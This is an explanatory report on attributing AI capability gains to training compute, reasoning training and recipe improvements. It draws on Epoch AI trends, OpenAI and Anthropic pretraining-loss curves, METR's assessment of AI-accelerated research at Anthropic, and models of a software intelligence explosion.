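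GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI estimates reported by Transformer. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and continuing that pattern would have required about 10^27 operations. According to You's estimate, such a run would have occupied at least 200,000 chips for months, out of the roughly 500,000 OpenAI had at the start of 2025. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve users and run experiments, and reasoning training offered similar gains with far less compute.

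OpenAI had good reasons to delay a larger pretraining run even if it expected the run to improve the model. Bob McGrew, its former chief research officer, argued that pretraining was on hold until the easy gains from reasoning ran out. GPT-4.5's reception is evidence that another method was a better use of compute in 2025, but it doesn't show that scaling had stopped working.

### When capabilities sped up

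If reasoning models brought a large gain, progress should have accelerated when developers introduced them. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with a 90% acceleration in April 2024. It also found that growth in METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% in October 2024. The time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time.

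Reasoning models could still be the cause even though April 2024 is five months before o1-preview came out, because the early date could come from the shape of the fitted line. Epoch AI later fitted a separate line to each kind of model and found that the frontier rose by 6 ECI points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. In September 2024 the reasoning line was already about 4.7 points above the other, a jump equal to about nine months of earlier progress.

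If extended backward, the reasoning line meets the non-reasoning line in February 2024. A fit that requires the two lines to join will therefore tend to date the change well before September, even if nothing changed until o1-preview. Some real improvement in early 2024 is also possible, because the best score rose from 127.6 in April to 130.0 in June, before any reasoning model appeared. But the uncertainty in each score is larger than that rise.

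Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the pattern on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, in which models write machine learning programs for unusual problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to early results and compared how well each predicted later ones. On the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall. These lines showed a jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well.

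WeirdML showed no acceleration, possibly because models get only five attempts at each problem and cannot use outside tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning has not emphasised. Alternatively, there may have been an acceleration that the data are too limited to show, since WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, so progress on other kinds of work may have sped up less.

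Epoch AI also points out that, within a few months, developers did more reinforcement learning, models began producing reasoning tokens, and companies used more compute to generate answers. The trends can show roughly when progress sped up, but not which of these changes mattered most or how much of the speedup was due to scale.

### One speedup arriving twice

Capability progress seemed to speed up again in late 2025, this time at Anthropic. In a November 2026 report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that progress had been about twice as fast since October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI helping with research, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

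The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed another explanation that month in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. The thread argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by about a factor of two, and that whichever company was moving faster set the frontier. Anthropic's later speedup could then come from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, as OpenAI's had in 2024. If the whole frontier had instead doubled its speed in 2024 and again in 2025, it would now be moving four times as fast as before.

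A rough check is to take each company's best ECI score at several dates from Epoch AI's data and calculate the average yearly gain.

| Company and period | Best score at start and end | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2023 to August 2024 | 126.2 to 129.1 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI, August 2024 to August 2025 | 129.1 to 150.0 | 20.9 |
| OpenAI, August 2025 to April 2026 | 150.0 to 161.7 | 16.5 |
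| Anthropic, July 2023 to October 2024 | 119.5 to 134.3 | 11.5 |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to September 2025 | 134.3 to 146.9 | 13.5 |
| Anthropic, September 2025 to June 2026 | 146.9 to 162.5 | 22.4 |

The timing fits nostalgebraist's account. OpenAI sped up in 2024 but did not speed up again, while Anthropic's rate changed little until late 2025 and then rose by about two-thirds. The sizes of these changes are much less certain, because each rate depends on only two scores. GPT-4's score could plausibly be anywhere from 120.8 to 130.1, so OpenAI's first rate could be far too low. OpenAI's second rate includes the one-off jump to reasoning models.

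Anthropic already had a reasoning model in February 2025, which is a difficulty for this explanation. That model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 7.5 points higher than the company's previous best, but its models then improved more slowly until the autumn. Adopting the method cannot by itself explain a speedup that began more than half a year later. For the explanation to hold, Anthropic must have greatly increased the scale of its reinforcement learning around that time, and public data on its training do not show whether it did.

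Another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), replotted METR's data in *dprkay's Shortform* and suggested a third reading, in which scores jumped when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model family larger than its Opus models, and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. The jump would be partly a gain from scale. dprkay attributes the faster rise to Anthropic's use of Mythos in its own research. In its report, METR argues against a jump alone as the explanation, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully compare the explanations.

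The explanations can also overlap, since AI systems that help with research could help build the tasks and software for larger reinforcement learning runs. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. Late adoption of reasoning training could therefore explain a sudden rise in Anthropic's test scores, but not the unusually fast fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026.

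## What the loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic can show

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published several years of pretraining loss for their own models. Outsiders can test released models but can rarely test the base models that existed before post-training. Each company measured its base models on one fixed text that it had kept out of training, so the trend doesn't depend on how a benchmark scores answers or on answer length. But neither company published the training compute of each model, so the curves don't separate the effects of scale from those of recipe changes.

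Measuring loss on a fixed text also favours models trained on similar text, so *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) does not use loss to compare models trained on different corpora.

### OpenAI's figures

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence a model gains from training to predict a very large body of text. He therefore proposed loss, or log-perplexity, as a common measure of progress. The test text comes from OpenAI's internal source code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German news report, lists the main loss values and the abilities Pachocki connects with them. The third column below converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

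| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Abilities that came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful chains of thought |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | at least 45% | Large advances in computer security and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | Major results on open mathematical problems |

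Pachocki argues that benchmarks soon become too easy, while falling loss has reliably signalled new abilities. Soon after OpenAI's researchers switched to the model with a loss of 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single internal chat thread. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not know which ones. He thinks a similar burst of discoveries in pretraining could come as early as 2027.

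The evidence linking loss to particular abilities comes from a few models, and OpenAI was also improving its reinforcement learning over the same years. Post-training may therefore have contributed as much to the mathematical results as the lower loss did. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning in a chain of thought greatly improves a model's abilities without reducing its perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach on this text, so equal falls in loss may not represent equal progress.

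The loss barely changed between GPT-4 and the recent models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. His conclusion about what made the models more capable is fair, but pretraining recipes could still have improved. If OpenAI trained a later base model with a fifth of GPT-4's compute and got the same loss, the recipe had a compute-equivalent gain of 5, and the company used it to save money instead of lowering the loss.

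### The break in February 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) and their colleague Tom Cunningham plotted the loss of 13 OpenAI models against release date. They left out an unreleased internal model and fitted two joined straight lines. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. According to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), other ways of fitting the trend give a recent rate four to ten times the earlier one.

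The difference between the two rates matters for Pachocki's expectations. OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 in five or six months at the recent rate, but would take about three years at the earlier one.

The earlier rate averages a fast decline and a slow one. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5, released in 2022, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, and then by only about 0.01 over the next two years. OpenAI's loss had therefore fallen quickly once before, when the company introduced a much larger model. Some of the 13 models may share a base model, since GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904. If so, the flat stretch includes fewer separate pretraining runs than models.

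Measurement problems could also have affected the shape of the curve. OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out text is small, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape is partly an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. If the newer tokenizer put 3% more text into each token, an equally good model would have a loss about 0.027 higher. That could have hidden some progress in 2024, but it cannot explain a fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

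Ord also objected that the test uses code, while recent models train on more code than older ones. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested whether the choice of text matters by measuring the perplexity of the base models behind 19 reasoning models with public parameters. The texts were code, web pages and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measurements correlated strongly, and the choice among them hardly changed Ivanov's estimate of how capability depends on perplexity. This makes Ord's objection less worrying, but it doesn't rule out that OpenAI's training data in 2026 came to resemble its own codebase more closely.

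### Possible causes of the break

If the fall in loss is real, it could come from larger runs, better recipes or both. The following table compares several explanations.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI trained much larger models with a similar recipe | New models lie on the same curve of loss against compute as older ones | Training compute of each base model |
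| OpenAI found a better recipe | New models have lower loss than older ones would have with the same compute | Old and new recipes trained with equal compute |
| OpenAI released a backlog of research and compute at once | Loss falls quickly, then more slowly once the backlog runs out | Dates of the main discoveries, and the loss of later models |
| AI systems sped up OpenAI's research | Loss keeps falling quickly as the systems improve, with similar speedups at other companies | Recipe gains found per month, with and without AI help |
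| Training data came to include more code | Loss falls more on code than on other text | Loss of the same models on prose and on unrelated code |
| The tokenizer or test conditions changed | The break shrinks when every model has the same test conditions | Loss in bits per byte, with error ranges |

The LessWrong user gw proposed the backlog explanation in reply to METR. In this account, OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pretraining while its researchers kept finding improvements and its chip supply kept growing. Once it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of research and its unused compute together. The model code-named Spud appeared around March 2026, close to the break in METR's fit.

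gw also tries to explain why several improvements followed so quickly. From the labels on OpenAI's chart, gw guesses that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same pretraining, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That would put five or six months between Spud and the later base model. Outside estimates of the largest training runs are usually three to four months, so OpenAI had time for a few successive increases in scale, some possibly overlapping. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and thinks METR should have included it.

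A backlog of earlier progress could create an apparent acceleration. The loss fell by about 0.15, or 0.04 a year, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model with a loss of 0.76, which existed by November 2026. If OpenAI's researchers had made progress at that steady rate, but a technical problem had kept it out of the base models until 2026, the curve would look much as it does, with a flat stretch followed by a steep fall.

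However, the explanation covers only the timing of the gains. The backlog contained both research and compute, so even if gw is right, scale could account for most of the fall in loss or for little of it. AI could also have helped, and METR separately credits it with much of the recent speedup at Anthropic. The unreleased OpenAI model has a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, so it is not clear that any backlog had run out by November.

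Anthropic's loss gives limited evidence that the faster fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 has a cause that is not specific to OpenAI. In an update to its analysis, METR wrote that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster that year, though less clearly. The change may be clearer at OpenAI partly because its loss had been nearly flat in the years before, while Anthropic's kept falling. Pretraining problems at OpenAI could explain that flat period but not an acceleration at Anthropic.

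### Why capability scores show no matching break

METR expected capability scores to show a similar break, because a base model's loss probably reflects at least some aspects of intelligence, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows one. Figures from Kaplan's reply to Pachocki, reproduced in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), help explain how loss and capability can diverge. The AECI in this table is a capability index with values close to the ECI's.

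| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI gained 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of this gain. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. Anthropic's models diverge in the same way, since Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. (Claude 3.6 Sonnet is a common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

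In a note of 5 December, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed that models differ in how effectively they use many output tokens. A model that can plan, check and correct its work over a long answer will score higher than one that can't, even if their base models are equally good. Models can write at length when they are scored for the ECI and METR's index, so their scores depend on this skill as well as on the base model. If OpenAI mainly improved its models' use of long answers in 2024 and 2025 and mainly improved its base models in 2026, its capability scores could rise steadily while its loss first stayed flat and then fell.

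The timing fits OpenAI's ECI scores, which rose fastest between August 2024 and August 2025, while loss changed little. But the explanation also requires that gains from long answers slowed at about the time loss began to fall. Otherwise, the scores would have risen faster in 2026. Gains could have slowed if OpenAI moved researchers and compute from improving long answers to lowering loss, though there is no direct evidence that it did. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis in a note that has had less review than its reports. A more direct test would be to give an old and a new base model the same reasoning training, then compare their scores at several answer lengths.

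Ivanov estimated how much progress does not show up in loss. In the same set of public models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, the ECI rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed perplexity. The best public models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of that rate (interval 35% to 75%) came without any improvement in loss. That share includes gains from better post-training, more reinforcement learning compute and better use of long answers, so it does not measure recipe gains alone. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to companies that keep their models private.

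### Anthropic's curve and its training compute

Kaplan replied to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. It runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a much higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Each company tests its models on its own code, so readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their values.

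Kaplan agrees that loss is useful in research, since it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But developers can shift the measured loss by changing how they arrange training or format the test. This could undermine Pachocki's proposal that companies agree not to go below certain loss values until they can monitor their models better. It also makes progress harder to attribute, because a lower loss might come from a change in format, a better recipe or more compute.

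Kaplan also wrote in the reply that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who worked with Kaplan on the 2020 scaling-law paper, added that many took far fewer. Kaplan still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

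These claims are compatible because a company also needs research compute to find better recipes. For example, a hypothetical company that runs 100 experiments of 10^24 operations each and 10 of 10^25 each uses 2 × 10^26 operations in total, more than twice as much as a final run below 10^26. More chips would let it test more ideas, and the resulting gain would count as algorithmic progress even if the final run stayed the same size. Kaplan's statement that algorithms dominated therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic could have made the same progress with less computing power overall.

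A rough calculation supports the claim about algorithms for recent Claude models. Anthropic said in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $2 per chip-hour, $30 million would cover 15 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, enough for about 2 × 10^25 operations at 40% of the chips' peak speed. A model at the limit of 10^26 operations would have used five times as much compute. The returns that Ho and colleagues measured from Llama models imply a gain of about 9 ECI points from a tenfold increase in compute, or 6 points from a fivefold increase.

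Anthropic's best score rose by about 21 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and June 2026. If its leading model in June was trained with less than 10^26 operations, extra training compute would explain less than a third of the rise. The rest would include any gains from longer answers and better recipes. This estimate also depends on a vague cost figure and on returns to compute measured in another company's older models, and the leading model could be one of the exceptions to Kaplan's statement.

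### Why outsiders overestimated the compute

Outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's training compute before. In March 2025, the writer Ethan Mollick added a correction to an article after Anthropic objected that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model. The software developer Willison quotes the correction. Kaplan now says that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. The two most common estimation methods can both produce overestimates.

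One way to estimate the compute used in a training run is from the company's chips. If a company runs 50,000 H100 chips for three months at 40% of peak speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. This is a reasonable estimate for one training run only if the company devotes all the chips to it. The same chips may also test recipes, train other models and answer users' questions, so an estimate based on a company's largest cluster is closer to an upper limit.

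The other method is to infer compute from performance or price. Suppose a new model performs as well as one trained on an older recipe with 3 × 10^26 operations, but its developer found a recipe that needs only a sixth of the compute, so the run took 5 × 10^25. An outsider who doesn't know about the new recipe will overestimate the compute by a factor of six. Any later analysis that uses this estimate will attribute the recipe's gain to scale, because the estimate was based on the older recipe.

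Such errors carry over directly into estimates of recipe progress. If the estimate of a newer model's compute is three times too high, its compute-equivalent gain over an older model will appear three times too small. Studies that rely on models with published compute, such as Meta's Llama, avoid this error but leave out many of the strongest models. Kaplan's figure corrects the general impression about Claude, but it does not make a new analysis possible, because two models whose compute differs tenfold could both fall under a limit of 10^26. The limit is also about 300 times GPT-3's training compute, so it allows for a great deal of scaling since 2020.

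### What the missing compute figures prevent

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed OpenAI's chart as evidence that pretraining still improves, but asked for the same plot against training compute instead of time. Without compute figures, even a comparison of two models is ambiguous. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.5 had similar loss. If OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 with a tenth of GPT-4.5's compute, the newer recipe was 10 times as compute-efficient. If both models used the same amount of compute, the pretraining recipe had not measurably improved.

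Outsiders also cannot infer compute from loss. The table shows how much more compute OpenAI would have needed to go from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 without changing its recipe, under three sets of assumptions. The first two rows use the exponent from the corrected Chinchilla formula and a guess at the lowest possible loss. The last row uses Ord's estimate that GPT-4.5 took ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and the assumption that every further tenfold increase lowers loss by the same 0.034.

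| Assumption | Increase in compute needed |
|---|---|
| Lowest possible loss is 0.3 | 5 times |
| Lowest possible loss is 0.6 | 41 times |
| Loss keeps falling as it did from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 26,000 times |

If OpenAI's training compute grew tenfold, scale would more than explain the fall in loss in the first case. Recipe changes would have to account for a roughly fourfold gain in the second case and a 2,600-fold gain in the third. None of these assumptions is reliable for OpenAI's models. The Chinchilla exponent was estimated from much smaller runs on ordinary text, and the fall in loss from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 could understate the improvement if the change of tokenizer raised GPT-4.5's measured loss.

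Compute figures would narrow this range but would not separate the effect of compute from that of the recipe, because the models differ in both. OpenAI or Anthropic would also have to publish how loss changes with compute within one recipe, which they could measure by training smaller models the same way.

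## What wrong attribution does to capability forecasts

A forecaster can misjudge what caused past progress and still predict the next few years well if training compute, research compute and staff keep growing at their old rates. Suppose again that scores rise by 10 points a year. One forecaster credits training compute with all 10 points, while another credits it with 3 and better recipes with 7. Both expect 30 more points in three years if the old growth rates hold. If only training compute stops growing, the first expects no further progress and the second expects 21 points over the same period.

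### When compute stops growing

Suppose training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and better recipes cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. Effective compute then grows 12.3-fold a year. If training compute stops growing but recipes keep improving at the same pace, effective compute grows threefold a year, which is 44% of the former rate on a logarithmic scale.

However, part of the recipe gain may come from old inventions that work better in larger runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. Suppose two-thirds of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude, comes from such inventions. That part disappears when compute stops growing. The remaining gain is the cube root of 3, or 1.44-fold a year, which is 15% of the former rate.

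| Situation | Yearly growth in effective compute | Share of the former rate | Years to gain a factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and recipes continue as before | 12.3 times | 100% | 2.8 |
| Compute growth halves, recipe gains independent of scale | 6.1 times | 72% | 3.8 |
| Compute growth halves, two-thirds of recipe gains depend on scale | 4.2 times | 57% | 4.8 |
| Compute stops, recipe gains independent of scale | 3 times | 44% | 6.3 |
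| Compute stops, two-thirds of recipe gains depend on scale | 1.44 times | 15% | 19 |

Halving compute growth also means halving it on the logarithmic scale, so compute grows about twofold a year instead of 4.1-fold. A forecaster who wrongly assumed that recipe gains were independent of scale would expect a thousandfold gain to take about six years after compute stopped growing, when it would take nineteen. The mistake would not show up during years of steady growth, because both assumptions predict the same progress then (first row).

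The table also assumes that researchers keep finding improvements at the old rate. But they find improvements by running experiments, and a shortage of chips or money that held back training runs would probably hold back experiments too.

### Tying recipe progress to research compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built this dependence into a forecast of METR's time horizon, which had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Their model has two equations:

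Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the factor by which recipes multiply that compute. F converts the resulting effective compute into a time horizon. In the second equation, E is research compute, λ sets how much E helps, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find as A rises.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that recipes improve at a rate proportional to E^λ/A^β. If research compute grows steadily, this rate settles down only when A^β grows as fast as E^λ. Recipes then improve at λ/β times the growth rate of research compute. If training and research compute grow at the same rate g, the time horizon grows at this rate:

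k × (1 + λ/β) × g

Here k, which they estimate at about 0.45, is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

The forecast doesn't depend on how much past progress came from scale or from recipes. It uses only the past ratio of time horizon growth to compute growth, because in this model more research compute produces better recipes. The split does matter if training compute and research compute grow at different rates. With λ/β at about 0.95, a value the researchers quote for OpenAI, stopping the growth of training compute while research compute kept growing would preserve about 49% of the former rate of time horizon growth.

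The model requires k to stay constant. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share a recipe. They estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon within each combination of family and benchmark. The figure rose to 95% after they corrected for how far developers had trained each model past the compute-optimal point.

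They consider this consistent with the theory but not decisive, because it comes from only two model families and the returns seemed to level off at the top. The Rosetta Stone study had also found an unexplained low return to compute for Llama 3.1. If k is too low, the residual progress attributed to recipes is too high. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that residual at 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37.

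The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which imply that compute growth slows from about 2028. The model then predicts a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, while the old trend predicts it in 2029. At 80% reliability, the model predicts the one-month horizon seven years later than the old trend does. The delay is longer for more distant milestones because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. If growth halves in 2028, a milestone that was two years away takes four years, and one that was five years away takes ten.

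Allowing the returns to compute to fall as compute grows lengthens the delays. The delay for a one-week horizon at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven. This version also fits the two model families slightly better. The long delays depend on a slowdown that had not reached Anthropic by late 2026. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

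The model's strongest assumption is that research compute is the only input to recipe progress, so extra researchers, human or AI, add nothing. Whitfill and colleagues state that this rules out a takeoff driven by software alone, and that their forecast holds only until such a takeoff begins. Adding human staff to the model changes the forecast little. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that could do researchers' work would change the forecast much more, because their number and ability could grow far faster than 1.6-fold a year.

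### Whether software alone could cause an explosion

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve the recipes for their successors so quickly that capabilities rise sharply with little new hardware. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, describe wide disagreement among experts. Some expect several years of progress in one year, while others expect the process to stall because new algorithms become harder to find or finding them takes more compute.

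Many models of the process turn on one number. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, defines it as

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is 1, doubling the research input doubles efficiency. The same chips can then run twice as much AI research labor, which doubles the input again. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

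In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, λ/β is the same ratio, so their value of 0.95 for OpenAI is just under the threshold. It comes from an estimate in which labor makes up about two-thirds of the research input and compute the rest. With compute fixed, doubling labor would multiply total input by only about 1.6, so an explosion would need an r of about 1.5. These values are rough. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some assumptions could change estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten.

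Wrong attribution affects the numerator of the fraction. In a hypothetical example from Davidson, researchers discover mixture-of-experts models when the technique saves only about 10% of compute, a 1.1-fold gain. Companies then increase training compute a thousandfold, and the gain rises to fourfold. Using the fourfold gain to calculate r would overstate what researchers could have achieved with fixed compute. On a logarithmic scale, the 1.1-fold gain is only 7% as large as the fourfold gain.

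Forethought argues that the dependence of algorithmic progress on scale could weaken or strengthen the case for an intelligence explosion. It weakens the case because past progress at fixed compute was slower than it looked. It could strengthen the case because each level of compute may make a new set of algorithms useful, so past progress is a poorer guide to how much remains. If an explosion began when training runs used 10^32 operations, there might be many useful algorithms to find that are worthless at 10^27. Forethought has no measurements of how many such algorithms exist.

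More compute may also make good ideas easier to recognize. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the amount of memory that attention needs. Researchers tested it in 2019 mostly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, so its value was not obvious until models grew. This casts doubt on plans that would let compute grow while holding back algorithms. One such plan, AI 2040, would raise training runs from 10^26 operations to 10^32 by 2035. Forethought expects that at that scale even a poor implementation of a scale-dependent idea would stand out, and that developers would struggle to avoid finding it.

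Davidson accepts that scale-dependent gains inflate r but argues that the error is small if companies measure progress often. Suppose a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 operations and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. There are two ways to calculate the gain from the new algorithms.

| Comparison | Compute used by the 2026 algorithms | Compute the 2025 algorithms would need | Gain |
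|---|---|---|---|
| At the 2026 scale | 3 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 3.3 |
| At the 2025 scale | 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 |

Davidson guesses that companies make the first comparison, but the second is the right one for an explosion with fixed compute. On a logarithmic scale, the second gain is about three-quarters of the first, so r falls by only a quarter. The error is small because compute grew only threefold between the two models. Older inventions such as the transformer don't affect the comparison, since both sets of algorithms include them.

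Comparisons over longer periods give a much larger correction. In Forethought's calculation, holding compute fixed roughly halves the rate of progress since 2017. If the first estimate of r were 1.5, cutting it by a quarter would leave about 1.1, which is above the threshold, while halving it would leave 0.75, which is below it.

Davidson's argument is sound for companies that measure every few months. But outsiders don't know how companies measure, and the public estimates that cover a decade need the larger correction. The second comparison also corrects only the size of each gain. The company found its 2026 algorithms while its research compute was growing, and it might have found fewer if that compute had stayed fixed. Davidson asks companies to publish both comparisons.

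### Data bottlenecks

If better data produced most past recipe gains, as Millidge argues, an intelligence explosion would also need a continuing supply of better data. Davidson considered this objection two months earlier in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). Davidson accepts that data bottlenecks could delay when AI matches human researchers, but concludes that after that point they would only slow an explosion.

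The amount of data is the smallest problem in this account, because efficiency gains produce the same capabilities with less compute and data, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments.

Data quality is harder to improve. Past improvements mostly came from extracting what people already knew, by filtering web pages, paying experts for worked answers or turning existing software into practice tasks. Once AI systems surpass the best human experts, they will have to make better data than any that exists. According to the article, they will probably do this by thinking for longer and setting problems that are easier to check than to solve.

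New techniques are also hard for models to learn. Current models learned about the transformer from the millions of posts, tutorials and programs that people have written about it. If AI systems invent a replacement, no such material will exist, and models learn less well than people do from a handful of examples. The systems would have to generate the material or improve how models learn.

The article's main argument is that each obstacle makes every step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose successive improvements would take 8, 4 and 2 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 12, 6 and 3 months, and progress still accelerates. Davidson would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

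The conclusion fails if the obstacles grow. If the first step took its normal time, the second twice its normal time and the third four times, each would take 8 months and progress would not accelerate. Nobody has measured how the difficulty of improving data changes beyond the level of human experts. Davidson's correction for scale may also apply to data. If much of the past growth in efficiency came from extracting human knowledge, an r calculated from that growth would be too high once that source ran out.

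Even in this article, Davidson conceded that scale-dependent algorithms could "very plausibly block" an explosion, because holding compute fixed might halve r. He classed this as a shortage of compute, not of data. The November argument about frequent measurement is therefore a change in his own estimate of the problem.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Forecasts of an explosion depend on whether AI is already speeding up research, and METR's November 2026 assessment is the most direct outside evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They estimated that progress on Anthropic's capability index, the AECI, had been 1.9 times as fast since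 October 2025 as from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but judged that other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

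Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% figure. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping. He defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

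In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, recipes must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double, because better recipes are only one source of progress. Improving recipes in turn takes both researchers' labor and research compute. If the two matter equally, the speedup in labor must be the square of the speedup in recipes.

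The required speedup therefore depends on the share of normal progress that came from recipes. If that share is s, recipes must improve 1 + 1/s times as fast.

| Recipes' share of normal progress | Speedup in recipe progress | Speedup in research labor |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 2.5 times | 6 times |
| 50% | 3 times | 9 times |
| 44% | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 10% | 11 times | 121 times |

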